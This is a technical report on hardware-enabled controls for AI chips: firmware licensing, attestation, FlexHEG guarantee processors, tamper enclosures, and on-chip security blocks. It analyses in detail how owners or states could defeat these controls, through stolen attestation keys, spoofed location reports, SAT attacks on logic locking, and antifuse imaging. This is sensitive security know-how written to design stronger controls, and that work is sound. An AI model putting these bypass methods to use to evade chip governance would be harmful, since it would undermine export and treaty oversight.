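Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining had more determined opponents. In February 2021, Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved the mining speed. The company wanted to keep the cards available for gamers. It said the driver, the chip and the firmware all helped enforce the limit. Less than three weeks later, Nvidia accidentally published a test version of its driver without the limit. It withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating.

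Nvidia introduced a stronger limiter that May. By August, mining software could recover about 70 percent of full speed. In May 2022, about a year after the limiter came out, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most affected cards.

Petrie thinks a license check would be simpler than the mining limiter because it doesn't need to distinguish between kinds of work. Attackers would have no detector to fool. But the check would be just as vulnerable to a mistaken release. If Nvidia signed one firmware file without the check, owners could keep that file and decline all later updates. They would also have more to gain than the miners did, since diverted AI chips have sold for $10,000 to $26,000 above the manufacturer's price.

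### What stolen attestation keys can do

The firmware design relies on attestation to confirm that owners have installed updates and used their old licenses. Attestation is also part of confidential computing, a set of features that protect a customer's code and data from the machine's operator. The customer checks the processor's signed report before sending any data.

In 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access could steal the private key that Intel processors use to sign these reports. The press report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes their attack, TEE.fail, which eavesdrops on the traffic between a processor and its memory. The researchers say their equipment cost less than $1,000. With the stolen key, an attacker can read or alter protected work while assuring the customer that the machine is secure. The key even lets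 a computer with another manufacturer's processor pass as a protected Intel machine.

An attacker could impersonate one Nvidia GPU with a valid report from another, without stealing a GPU key. This worked because the reports were not tied to a particular virtual machine, the isolated part of a computer that a cloud customer rents.

Keys stored inside the GPU are probably harder to reach. Tee and Happel (2026) suggest in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that attackers could extract them with laboratory instruments such as laser scanning microscopes and focused ion beams, which can make microscopic changes to circuits. The studies they cite for these methods examined other kinds of chip. Still, Nvidia does not claim in its documentation, which they also cite, that its confidential computing resists advanced physical attacks.

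An owner with a stolen attestation key could send the authorizer false reports, such as claiming that licenses still in storage had been used up or that a chip in Shenzhen was still in Kuala Lumpur. The key wouldn't let anyone forge a license, because the chip checks licenses with a public key. Scher and Thiergart call protection of the attestation key the main security issue for location checks made by the chip.

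The damage from one stolen key depends on how the authorizer keeps its records. If the authorizer accepts any genuine key as proof that a chip can be trusted, a group hiding 10,000 chips needs only one key. The group needs 10,000 keys if each chip has its own and the authorizer gives each key only one chip's worth of licenses.

### A processor that watches the chip

A stronger lock could use its own processor and keep its secrets in an enclosure that erases them if someone breaks in. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call this a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned their work, which follows the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024*.

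Each AI chip, or group of chips, would share an enclosure with a "guarantee processor". This processor would monitor the data and instructions entering and leaving the chips, and could encrypt them or sign statements about them. Its design would be open source so that rival governments could inspect it. An owner might use it only to prove a claim, such as how many operations went into a model, without revealing the code. The processor could also enforce rules, such as requiring a current license.

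Petrie and colleagues suggest that it could block the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update every three months or so. This requirement would itself be an off-switch, triggered when no update is installed. Petrie and Aarne would also let each license specify the oldest firmware version that a chip may run. Owners would then have to install security repairs to keep their chips working, which the firmware design had trouble ensuring.

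Petrie and Aarne put the guarantee processor on the path data take into and out of the AI chip. They call a component in this position an interlock. It can stop the data, and it doesn't have to rely on the chip's internal measurements. A processor beside the data path would be easier to install, but an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

An interlock has to handle a great deal of data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes per second with neighboring chips and perform 1.98 × 10^15 simple operations per second, so encrypting these exchanges would use the equivalent of

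900 × 10^9 × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3.4 percent

of the chip's computing power. Encrypting all traffic with the chip's main memory would take about 11 percent, and encrypting the 128 gigabytes per second that can leave for the wider network about 0.5 percent. Dedicated encryption circuits might reduce these costs.

By these figures, the network card is the better place for the interlock, and another company could replace the card without redesigning the AI chip. But data that pass between chips inside a server or rack don't go through the network card. Some of Nvidia's newer racks link 72 GPUs this way. To monitor their work, the card would need direct access to the GPUs' memory.

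Nvidia has since extended its encryption to whole racks. Its Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every link among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to VentureBeat. This suggests that encryption speed need not be an obstacle to FlexHEG. However, customers still have to trust Nvidia's hardware and keys, and rival governments might not.

### Counting work across many chips

An interlock could also limit the total computation that goes into a model, which a license for a single chip can't do. This is difficult because adding up the chips' reports can count the same operations twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back with a total of 3,000. If the first chip adds this total to its own 2,000, it gets 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000 operations.

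Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate count for each chip. Every message includes the sender's list of counts, and the receiver keeps the higher number for each chip. A list covering a million chips would be roughly 30 megabytes.

A developer could still stop a training run just below the limit, save the model, and load it into a new run as if it were outside data. Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to explain such data, or make the developer wait before using them. With a limit of 10^26 operations per run, a model needing 10^27 operations would take ten runs. If each wait were three months, the nine waits between runs would add 27 months (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and give 30 months).

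Because the guarantee processor is still a single checkpoint, a flaw in its software could defeat the whole system without anyone opening the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting when two agree, which would help if only one had the flaw. Ansari also points out that nobody has published how much performance a chip loses when all its traffic goes through such a processor.

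### When a broken seal is enough

A tamper-evident enclosure leaves a lasting trace when someone opens it, while a tamper-responding one disables the chip or erases its secrets. Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient for checking what chips have done, provided inspectors can visit. An AI company that breaks domestic rules and a state that secretly violates a treaty both want to avoid detection, and neither could easily open thousands of enclosures without being found out. Ansari favors tamper evidence as the general standard for treaties.

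A chip needs a tamper response if it must remain locked even when its owner no longer cares about detection. Otherwise a state could leave a treaty, open the enclosures and remove the locks. An inspector is also unlikely to visit a smuggled H100 in Shenzhen, so a broken seal would make no difference. Even if the authorizer learned of the tampering, it could only stop issuing licenses, which the opened chip would no longer need.

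Erasing keys protects a customer's data, but the chip will keep computing unless it needs one of those keys to work. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to disable a chip permanently. Charged capacitors could send a damaging voltage through it, and manufacturers could add them to existing designs. Thousands or millions of antifuses throughout the chip could also change state to make it unusable, but the manufacturer would have to include them from the start.

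Physical destruction is another option. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (Sencan, 2025) reports tests of commercial detonators and other explosives on Nvidia P100s, an older data center chip. A detonator cost about $9. Of eight arrangements, four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three left it intact or had no clear effect. The tests did not include a sensor to detect tampering. A product would also need permits, trained handlers, and a container safe enough for shipping, so the detonator's price understates the full cost.

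Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor, so an attacker who took over the processor through the network couldn't order the destruction of every chip.

### Detecting a break-in

An enclosure can detect intrusion with a fine pattern of conductors in its walls. Cutting or moving them changes their electrical resistance or capacitance (their ability to store charge). Another method sends radio waves through the enclosure and detects changes in how they reflect. Tests of the radio prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite have so far used only metal probes. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation, sudden temperature changes or disturbances in the power supply. Any one of several sensors could trigger the response, so an attacker would have to disable more than one to prevent it.

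The sensors need a battery to work while the chip is unplugged. If an empty battery triggers destruction, a chip left too long in a warehouse will destroy itself. If it doesn't, a smuggler can wait for the battery to run down.

A physical unclonable function (PUF) could remove the need for a battery. A PUF is a circuit whose responses depend on random manufacturing variation. The chip would measure the conductors in the enclosure wall and turn the result into a secret key. Damage to the wall would change the measurements and so destroy the key. But producing a key might take seconds, while active sensors can respond in milliseconds. The key must also unlock something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. If an employee leaked one readable copy of that firmware, a skilled attacker might use it on every chip.

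Some small devices already have strong enclosures, especially devices that protect secret keys for banks and companies. At the time of their report, Petrie and Aarne found four on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such equipment. They knew of no public break of these devices, although researchers had broken an older IBM model. They still expected that states could defeat the best existing enclosures, but the cost per device was unknown, and it matters a great deal to anyone planning to unlock 10,000 chips.

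### Heat, repairs and false alarms

AI chips are much harder to enclose because they produce so much heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. A barrier between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. A larger enclosure could contain the cooler too, but air or liquid would then have to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air through a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path for a tool, with radio sensors to detect changes in its shape. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop could pass heat to a second loop outside.

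Larger enclosures would be quicker to develop because they need not fit tightly around each chip, but they would make repairs harder. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, training stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected stops. If that share applied to all the stops, a sealed rack of 72 chips with the same failure rate would have about 11 hardware faults a year. Restarting would clear some faults, but others would require opening the rack. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the rack could keep working after a few failures.

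A false alarm would be more expensive than a fault if the response destroyed the hardware. Suppose an enclosure triggers by mistake once in 1,000 years on average. With one chip in each enclosure, a cluster of 10,000 chips would lose ten a year, worth $250,000 at $25,000 each. With 72 chips in each enclosure, false alarms would happen about once every seven years, but each would destroy $1.8 million of chips. The average annual loss is the same, though losing a whole rack at once would probably disrupt a training job more.

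Petrie and colleagues accept that early versions might rely on locks, seals, cameras and simple sensors. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a tamper-evident enclosure based on existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years of work and could be ready in one to three years. They expect that new chips with FlexHEG built in would take about 4 to 8 years to displace older hardware in frontier AI development. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be ready to retrofit after less than two years of work, but in April 2026 Ansari still placed FlexHEG in the research stage.

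At least one company, TamperSec, is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a job advertisement, jonathan h writes that its product prevents nanometer-scale changes to AI chips, but the advertisement includes no test results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) lists the company's approach among current proposals for verifying how AI chips are used. Another approach is to guard the building. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes equipment that operators could add to existing data centers, with guards and inspections to make sure it is installed correctly. This could suit a treaty, but it can't control chips that have been smuggled out of the building.

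### Identifying a chip without a stored key

Tee and Happel propose identifying GPUs by their manufacturing differences, which would leave no attestation key to steal. Their program makes many parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter. The order in which they succeed varies slightly from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. The order also depends on the program's input, a number called a seed. Before a chip was sold, someone would record its fingerprints for many seeds. The authorizer could later send the chip an unused seed from that record and compare the chip's answer with the recorded one, perhaps before issuing a license.

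In a test on 24 Nvidia H200s, the program identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. When Tee and Happel ran it twice and kept the better match, it was right every time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 percent. They have not yet shown that the fingerprints remain stable after transport, restarts or temperature changes, or can distinguish among many more chips. An attacker might also learn to simulate a chip's answers. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) presents a related method for cloud customers, which measures delays between a GPU's processing units and its memory.

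Tee and Happel registered each chip using eight runs per seed, and each run took about 2.9 seconds. At that rate, recording fingerprints for enough seeds to allow one check a day over three years would take about seven hours per chip.

The length of each run is a bigger problem for checking location, the purpose Tee and Happel designed the method for. A 1 percent variation in the running time is 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km by fiber and back. An owner who made the program run 1 percent faster could hide a move from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen.

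## Designs with thousands of checkpoints: blocks that verify signatures

With firmware licensing or a guarded processor, anyone who defeats one check can use the whole chip. In September 2025, Petrie proposed replacing that check with thousands of security blocks scattered through the chip. Each block verifies its own licenses and controls a small piece of the chip's ordinary work. Petrie argues that the owner of a smuggled chip would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Manufacturers can't add blocks to finished chips, so the design could only protect future generations of chips.

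### Inside a security block

Each block contains a random number generator for nonces, a circuit that verifies signatures, the authorizer's public key, a counter that holds the usage allowance, and the essential logic that the block runs or halts. The allowance rises and falls as in the exchange described earlier, but each block counts only the operations it permits and halts only its own essential logic.

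Each block exchanges nonces and licenses with the authorizer separately. A license for one block doesn't work on another because their nonces differ, so a chip with 10,000 blocks needs 10,000 licenses for each renewal.

A block that adds numbers in a busy part of the chip would use up its allowance faster than one on a rarely used data route, so the authorizer would have to set allowances to suit the busiest blocks. A block that works on every clock cycle of an H100 performs about 1.6 × 10^14 operations a day, which fits in a 48-bit counter.

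The public key is part of the wiring. Factories print circuits through masks, which work like stencils, so all chips made with the same masks have the same key. The factory could instead write the key into antifuses after printing the chip, but then someone could write the wrong key, by mistake or on purpose. A wired-in key is also easier to audit, because inspectors who take one chip apart can see which key the others should have.

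Nobody can replace a chip's public key later, so a thief who copied the authorizer's private key could license every chip with the matching public key for as long as those chips lasted. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage. With wired-in keys, each batch would need at least one new mask.

### What a block controls

In Petrie's design, a block's essential logic can be anything the chip needs to work properly. His simplest example is a switch that routes packets of data inside the chip. It reads the first bit of a packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 or right for a 1. Other blocks could add numbers. When a block's allowance reaches zero, its switch stops forwarding packets or its adder stops adding.

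This freedom helps designers avoid slowing the chip. At 1.8 billion clock cycles per second, a signal has about 0.56 nanoseconds to get through each stage of a calculation. Some stages need nearly all of that time, but others finish early, and Petrie would put the blocks in those.

Inside each block, the transistors of the license check would sit right next to those of the essential logic, a switch or adder, so that anyone altering the check risks breaking that logic too. Some blocks could also go in hard-to-reach places, such as the control layer inside a stack of memory chips.

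The blocks are useless if a program can avoid them, so Petrie wants auditors to examine the chip's layout and confirm that every path for calculations and data runs through several blocks. The fastest version of the H100 has 132 processing cores, so 10,000 blocks would allow about 75 per core, and 1,000 would allow seven or eight.

The more blocks a chip has, the more likely it is that at least one will have a manufacturing fault. If a chip needs all 10,000 blocks to work, and the manufacturer wants to lose at most 1 percent of its chips to faulty blocks, each block can have no more than about a one in a million chance of being faulty. Chip makers already switch off defective cores and sell the rest of the chip, so they could do the same with a core that contains a faulty block. That wouldn't help if the faulty block routed data between cores.

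### An untrusted messenger

Some part of the chip has to collect the nonces, send them out and deliver the licenses that come back. Petrie suggests using a small controller like those already in Nvidia's chips. Petrie and Aarne note that AI chips often have reprogrammable processors on the main piece of silicon, so the controller may need little new hardware. It must work before any license arrives, so no security block can control the circuits that the controller depends on.

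The controller doesn't have to be secure, because each block verifies its own licenses. An owner who rewrote the controller's software could make it lose licenses or send them to the wrong blocks, but a block would reject a license for another block's nonce, and the chip would halt. In the firmware design, altered software on the same kind of controller could unlock the whole chip. Even with verifying blocks, a hacker who broke into a lawful owner's controllers could stop the chips by withholding their licenses.

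### One thousand blocks or ten thousand

Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip in one calculation and 10,000 in another. The table below gives the main quantities for both, using his paper's assumptions of 128-bit nonces, 40,000 transistors per block, and a million chips that receive two licenses per block per day for five years.

| | 1,000 blocks per chip | 10,000 blocks per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an 80-billion-transistor chip | 0.05% | 0.5% |
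| Nonces one chip sends per renewal | 16 kB | 160 kB |
| Nonces 10,000 chips send per renewal | 160 MB | 1.6 GB |
| Signatures the authorizer makes per second | 23,000 | 231,000 |
| Licenses issued in five years | 3.65 trillion | 36.5 trillion |
| Chance that a new nonce matches an old one | 1.1 × 10^-26 | 1.1 × 10^-25 |

Petrie's total of 36 trillion past licenses is ten times what his inputs give. It would be right for 10,000 blocks, so he may have changed one number and not the other. His conclusion that nonces practically never repeat holds either way. If all 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips generated a new nonce every second for five years, the chance that any nonce matched one from 36.5 trillion old licenses would be about one in six million. This assumes that the generators produce properly random numbers, and Petrie would combine several sources of randomness in case an attacker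 biases one.

The error in the estimate of nonce traffic matters more. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes per exchange, which is roughly right for 1,000 blocks but too low by a factor of 16 for 10,000. With daily renewal, an isolated site with 10,000 chips would then send out 1.6 gigabytes a day, rather than the 100 megabytes his figure implies. A thief who replaced every nonce with stolen data would need 625 days to smuggle out a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, and no chip would receive a license during that time. Stealing a one-gigabyte file is more realistic. It would take less than two weeks if the thief replaced 5 percent of the nonces, though about 500 chips would be idle meanwhile.

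More blocks also mean more work for the authorizer. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, it would have to make 231,000 signatures per second, using private keys that Petrie wants to keep inside certified security hardware. Licensing each block once a week would cut the rate to about 17,000 per second.

### How large a block would be

Petrie bases the size of a block on its signature circuit, which he puts at about 9,000 gates. At four transistors per gate, that makes 36,000 transistors. He rounds this up to 40,000, so 10,000 blocks would take up

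10,000 × 40,000 / (80 × 10^9) = 0.5 percent

of a chip with as many transistors as the H100. The rounding leaves about 1,000 gates for everything else in the block. Storing the nonce and the counter could use up nearly all of them, since each of their 176 bits takes five or six gates.

The figure of 9,000 gates comes from Wenger and Hutter's *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (2011). Their processor takes up the area of 8,958 simple gates, but it handles only the arithmetic behind these signatures. To verify a signature, a block must also compute a digest of the message and carry out several further calculations. Wenger and Hutter's *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations* (2011) describes two circuits that perform the complete verification. One needs 15,747 gates and the other 16,618, or about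 63,000 and 66,000 transistors. With these circuits, 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.8 percent of the chip.

The smaller design also uses short keys, of 163 bits. The best known methods for finding a private key of that length take about 2^80 steps, which a state might manage. Every block made with the same masks would then accept licenses signed with that key. Current standards require at least 224 bits, and 256 is common. Wenger and Hutter cite an older processor, by Johannes Wolkerstorfer, that handles numbers of up to 256 bits and takes 24,000 to 31,000 gates. If each block took 31,000 gates, 10,000 blocks would use about 1.6 percent of the chip.

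Petrie's figure of less than 1 percent therefore looks somewhat optimistic for 10,000 blocks with modern-length keys. The space needed would still be modest, and 1,000 blocks would need only a tenth as much.

Verification takes little time or energy. Wenger and Hutter's two complete circuits need 0.9 and 1.4 million clock cycles per signature, which is 14 milliseconds or less at a slow clock speed of 100 million cycles per second. Verifying one license in each of 10,000 blocks would use about 0.4 to 0.6 joules in total, even with the old manufacturing process they assumed. Nvidia's B200 uses that much energy in about half a millisecond at full power.

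Nobody has reported building a security block in silicon. Petrie's paper describes a design but no test chip, and Wenger and Hutter's figures come from design software. Ansari classes the blocks as technically plausible but lacking a working prototype. He cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that widespread deployment would take another 4 years. On that estimate, if development began at the end of 2026, chips with these features would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

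Part of the difficulty is fitting the blocks among the chip's other circuits. Petrie considers the basic process standard, because chip designers routinely add small ready-made circuits from other companies. But he accepts that thousands of blocks could complicate the layout, and that a flaw in them could stop lawful chips from working. A test chip would show how serious these problems are.

### Blocks with a shared key

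Petrie would give some blocks a shared key instead of a public one, to guard against quantum computers. The factory writes a secret 256-bit key into each block's antifuses and gives the authorizer a copy. When the block sends a nonce, the authorizer uses AES-256, a standard encryption method, to compute a code from the nonce and the key. The block does the same calculation and accepts the license if the results match.

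Unlike a signature block, a shared-key block holds a secret that an attacker could extract and use to forge licenses for that block. Petrie would give each block a different key, so that extracting one wouldn't unlock the others.

A chip with 10,000 shared-key blocks would hold 320 kilobytes of secret keys, and the authorizer would need copies of all of them to answer the chip's requests. For a million chips, the copies would fill a 320-gigabyte database, and anyone who stole it could license every shared-key block on those chips. An attacker could also steal the keys from the factory that writes them to the chips.

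An attacker could also learn a key without opening the block, by measuring how the chip's power use or radio emissions vary during encryption. *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) presents a circuit that hides the simplest of these patterns. Prototypes resisted first-order attacks, which look at one point in the measurements at a time, and one kind of attack that combines two points. Moradi, Poschmann and colleagues added a different defense to their own AES circuit but found the circuit still vulnerable to some sophisticated attacks.

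Petrie cites Zhang and colleagues for the size of an AES circuit, which he gives as 20 square micrometers in a 40-nanometer manufacturing process. Their abstract gives no absolute area, only a saving of at least 55 percent compared with an earlier protected design. The figure is also far too small for a circuit of this kind. Moradi and colleagues needed 2,400 gates for an unprotected AES circuit with a shorter key, which they believed was the smallest reported at the time. Fitting that many gates into 20 square micrometers would leave

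20 / 2,400 ≈ 0.008 square micrometers

for each gate, a square about 90 nanometers wide. A four-transistor gate made with that process typically takes nearly 1 square micrometer, so even the smallest AES circuit would need about 2,000 square micrometers, 100 times the quoted area.

Petrie expects tens of thousands of these blocks to fit in less than 1 percent of a modern chip, and that conclusion still holds after the correction. A compact AES circuit with protection against power measurements needs around 6,000 gates, or 24,000 transistors. If the random number generator, the longer key and the other parts brought the total to 40,000 transistors, 20,000 blocks would take up 1 percent of an H100-sized chip.

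Some of Petrie's ideas for later versions would require even signature blocks to hold secrets. He suggests that blocks could log the work they have permitted, with each block authenticating its own entries. To do that, a block would need its own secret, which an attacker could extract and use to forge entries.

### Older research on locking chips

Since at least 2007, engineers have tried to lock chips after manufacture, mainly to stop piracy. Many chip designers pay another company, called a foundry, to make their chips. The foundry needs the complete design, so it could make extra chips and sell them without the designer's knowledge. Koushanfar's *Hardware Metering* surveys methods that let designers track chips after they leave the factory.

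Alkabani and Koushanfar, in *Active Hardware Metering for Intellectual Property Protection and Security*, let the designer lock each chip and disable it remotely. They added states to the chip's control logic. Random manufacturing variation determines which state a new chip starts in, and only the designer knows which inputs lead from there to normal operation. In *Active Control and Digital Rights Management of Integrated Circuit IP Cores*, they gave each of several circuits on a chip its own lock, which that circuit's designer could open or close remotely. Petrie's design also puts many locks on one chip, but it uses them together against a single owner.

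Another early method is closer to a license that has to be renewed. *Microchip fingerprints used to lock out chip pirates*, a 2008 press report, describes work by Koushanfar, Alkabani and Miodrag Potkonjak in which a chip continually checks its physical fingerprint as it runs and can be switched on or off depending on the result.

In 2008, Jarrod Roy, Koushanfar and Igor Markov introduced logic locking, also known as logic encryption. The designer adds gates with extra inputs, and the circuit works correctly only if those inputs receive the right secret bits. For example, an added gate might leave a signal unchanged when its secret bit is 0 and invert it when the bit is 1. The foundry never learns the bits, because the designer has them stored in the chips after manufacture. According to *HOST 2015 paper and code online*, a web post about an attack on these schemes, designers used simple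 gates because a real cipher such as AES would have taken up too much of the chip.

The simple gates proved weak. In *Evaluating the security of logic encryption algorithms*, Subramanyan, Ray and Malik (2015) attacked them with a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of logical statements true. The attacker needs the locked design and a working chip whose inputs and outputs are accessible. The solver finds inputs for which different keys would give different outputs, and the chip's output rules out the keys that don't match. If each output ruled out half the remaining keys, 128 outputs would reveal a 128-bit key. All six schemes examined in the paper were vulnerable, and the attack unlocked 418 of 441 test circuits, or 95 percent. According to the web post, the attack often worked even when the lock increased the circuit's area by half.

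Designers responded with locks such as SARLock and Anti-SAT, in which each answer rules out very few keys. But a wrong key then causes very few errors, so a pirated chip would work almost normally. Designers therefore combined the new locks with the old ones. Shen and Zhou defeated locks strengthened with SARLock in *Double DIP*. *SAT-based Bit-flipping Attack on Logic Encryptions* describes a method that separates the two kinds of lock and attacks each differently. Other defenses relied on the difficulty of reaching circuits that store data between steps, assuming that an attacker would need the chip's built-in test connections. Kasarabada, Chen and Vemuri examined whether the attack would work on such circuits without those connections in *On SAT-Based Attacks On Encrypted Sequential Logic Circuits*.

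### Would the same attack work on signatures?

The satisfiability attack finds a fixed secret that makes a chip work. Petrie's signature blocks have no such secret, and each license works only for the current nonce. Using a solver to find a license that the circuit would accept amounts to forging a signature, which no known solver can do in a practical time at standard key lengths. Watching a licensed chip wouldn't help much either, because signature methods are designed to stay secure even when an attacker has seen many valid signatures.

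Shared-key blocks contain a fixed secret, so the attack applies to them in principle. The solver would have to recover a 256-bit AES key from nonces and licenses, which AES is designed to prevent, and no known solver comes close to doing it. Petrie can use real cryptography where earlier designers used simple gates, because the few tens of thousands of transistors it needs are a tiny part of an AI chip.

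Logic locking has one advantage over security blocks. It hides part of the circuit's function, so a foundry without the secret bits can't just remove the lock. Anyone can see what a security block's essential logic does, such as routing a packet or adding two numbers, so a dishonest foundry could make chips in which that logic works without a license. The owner of a finished chip could try to make the same change with laboratory equipment. Ansari considers it a weakness that the blocks lie exposed across the chip, with no tamper-proof barrier around them all.

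To detect changes made at the foundry, Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips and photographing their circuits. Suppose a covert group had 10,000 chips altered in a production run of a million. Inspectors would need to examine about 300 chips to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If each chip is worth $25,000, the inspectors would destroy $7.5 million worth of chips. They would also need images sharp enough to show a small change in any of the thousands of blocks.

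## Checks without cryptography: shared secret bits, one-way counters and physical wear

All the signature-checking blocks on a chip depend on the same mathematics. If a state secretly found a quick way to forge signatures, every block would accept its forged licenses. This would be a common-mode failure, meaning one flaw that defeats many supposedly independent checks. Petrie therefore suggests giving each chip some blocks that use no cryptography.

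A check is non-cryptographic if its security rests on a stored secret or a physical fact rather than on the difficulty of a mathematical problem. The shared-key blocks store a secret but don't qualify, because they would fail if someone broke AES. Non-cryptographic checks can use secret bits that the chip shares with the authorizer, counters that can't run backward, or physical effects such as manufacturing variation and wear.

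### Secret bits that licenses use up

In Petrie's design, the factory writes 10,000 random bits into the antifuses of each block and gives the authorizer a copy. The block's nonce picks 50 of the 10,000 positions, and a valid license contains the bits stored there. The block only has to compare the license's bits with its own, so a quantum computer wouldn't help an attacker. An owner who knew none of the bits would need 36 million years to try all 2^50 possible licenses at one guess per second.

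But each genuine license reveals up to 50 more bits of the secret to the owner. To slow this down, Petrie would license these blocks monthly instead of daily. He allows for roughly 100 licenses over five years, with 60 for the monthly renewals and about 40 to replace allowances that chips lose when the power goes off. At worst, 100 licenses reveal 5,000 bits, or half the secret. The owner would then have to guess an average of 25 bits for each new nonce, which Petrie estimates would take 2^25 guesses. He would slow the block down so that each guess takes a second and the whole search takes about a year.

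A recalculation, which is not Petrie's, moves this estimate in both directions. Nonces don't always ask for exactly 25 unknown bits. Occasionally one asks for only 15, and a guess then succeeds once in 33,000 tries. These lucky nonces help the attacker more than the unlucky ones hurt. Suppose the owner knows half the bits and every guess meets a fresh random nonce. Each bit is then right with a probability of 0.75, because the owner knows half of them and guesses half of the rest correctly. The chance of getting the whole license right is

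0.75^50 ≈ 5.7 × 10^-7,

so the owner needs about 1.8 million tries on average. That takes three weeks.

However, 100 licenses would not normally reveal 5,000 bits, because random nonces sometimes ask for the same position again. The expected number is

10,000 × (1 − 0.995^100) ≈ 3,940.

With 39.4 percent of the secret known, each bit is right with a probability of 0.697, and the average search takes about 68 million tries, or 2.2 years at one guess per second. Petrie's estimate of one year is therefore reasonable for exactly 100 licenses, but the search time changes very quickly with the number of licenses. The table gives the average search time for one block at the same rate, with 50 and 100 bits per license.

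| Licenses the owner has seen | 50 bits per license | 100 bits per license |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 345 years | 2.4 million years |
| 100 | 2.2 years | 19 years |
| 120 | 104 days | 128 days |
| 150 | 8 days | 35 hours |
| 200 | 7 hours | 17 minutes |

An owner who received one license a month and never lost power would see only 60 licenses in five years. One power cut a month, each requiring a replacement license, would raise the total to 120 and reduce the search time from centuries to about three months. An owner could also cause power cuts deliberately to collect more bits. The authorizer would therefore have to limit replacement licenses, which would leave some honest owners with halted chips after a year with many power cuts.

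Doubling the bits per license makes each guess harder but also reveals the secret faster, so it improves security only up to about 120 licenses and weakens it after that. Under Petrie's worst-case assumption that no position ever comes up twice, 100 licenses of 100 bits would reveal the entire secret. Lengthening the secret works better. With 20,000 bits in each block and 50 per license, the average search after 100 licenses would take about 1,600 years, and the block could issue 200 nonces before its protection fell to 2.2 years.

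The block must also discard its nonce after every wrong answer. If it kept the nonce, an owner could wait for one with few unknown bits and try every combination of them. With half the secret known, this would take about an hour and a half instead of three weeks. But discarding nonces lets a hacker disrupt a lawful data center by sending wrong answers while real licenses are on their way. The owner would then need replacement licenses, which reveal more of the secret.

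A successful guess yields one license, and the owner has to start again when it runs out. At 2.2 years per successful guess, a block would work for about one month in 26. The block runs continuously only if the next search takes less than a month, which happens after about 135 licenses. But the owner can attack all the blocks on a chip at once. With 10,000 blocks, unlocking the last one would take about ten times as long as the average search.

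The design also gives the authorizer more secret data to protect. The secrets for a million chips with 10,000 of these blocks each would fill 12.5 terabytes, compared with 320 gigabytes for shared AES keys. A chip would probably need far fewer blocks, since they are mainly a backup in case the signatures fail.

### Reading the bits by imaging

All these search times assume that the owner learns the secret only from licenses. Antifuse makers have long encouraged this assumption, and one claimed that physically reading the bits was "virtually impossible". Laboratories could already examine single antifuses with a powerful electron microscope, but this cost about $3,000 per bit, so a 10,000-bit secret would cost up to $30 million to read.

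Researchers at the security company IOActive published a much cheaper method in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025). They used a focused ion beam to image many antifuses at once. The beam leaves electric charge on the chip, and blown antifuses drain it away and show up brighter. The researchers attacked the RP2350, a small processor that Raspberry Pi launched in August 2024. After a day of preparation, they imaged 4,096 antifuses in about an hour. A focused ion beam machine costs several hundred thousand dollars, but a university may rent one out for about $200 an hour, or twice that with an operator.

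The work was an entry in a public contest. Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* says that the company offered $10,000 to the first person to extract a secret from the chip's antifuse memory. Nobody succeeded within a month, so the company extended the deadline and doubled the prize. By the end of 2024 it had four valid entries, and it paid all of them in full.

Raspberry Pi wrote that IOActive had "(almost)" demonstrated the extraction of stored bits. In this memory, two neighboring antifuses share one electrical contact, and the image shows only whether at least one of them is blown. At a conference in August 2025, Zonenberg and colleagues said their first attempt to separate the pairs had failed and they had not had time to try again.

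Even this incomplete image would do serious damage to Petrie's secret. Suppose the bits are random. A quarter of the pairs look dark, which means that both bits are 0. In the other pairs, each bit is 1 with a probability of two thirds. The attacker's chance of getting any one bit right is therefore

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.75,

the same as if licenses had revealed half the secret. A brand-new block would have lost as much protection as one that had revealed 5,000 bits.

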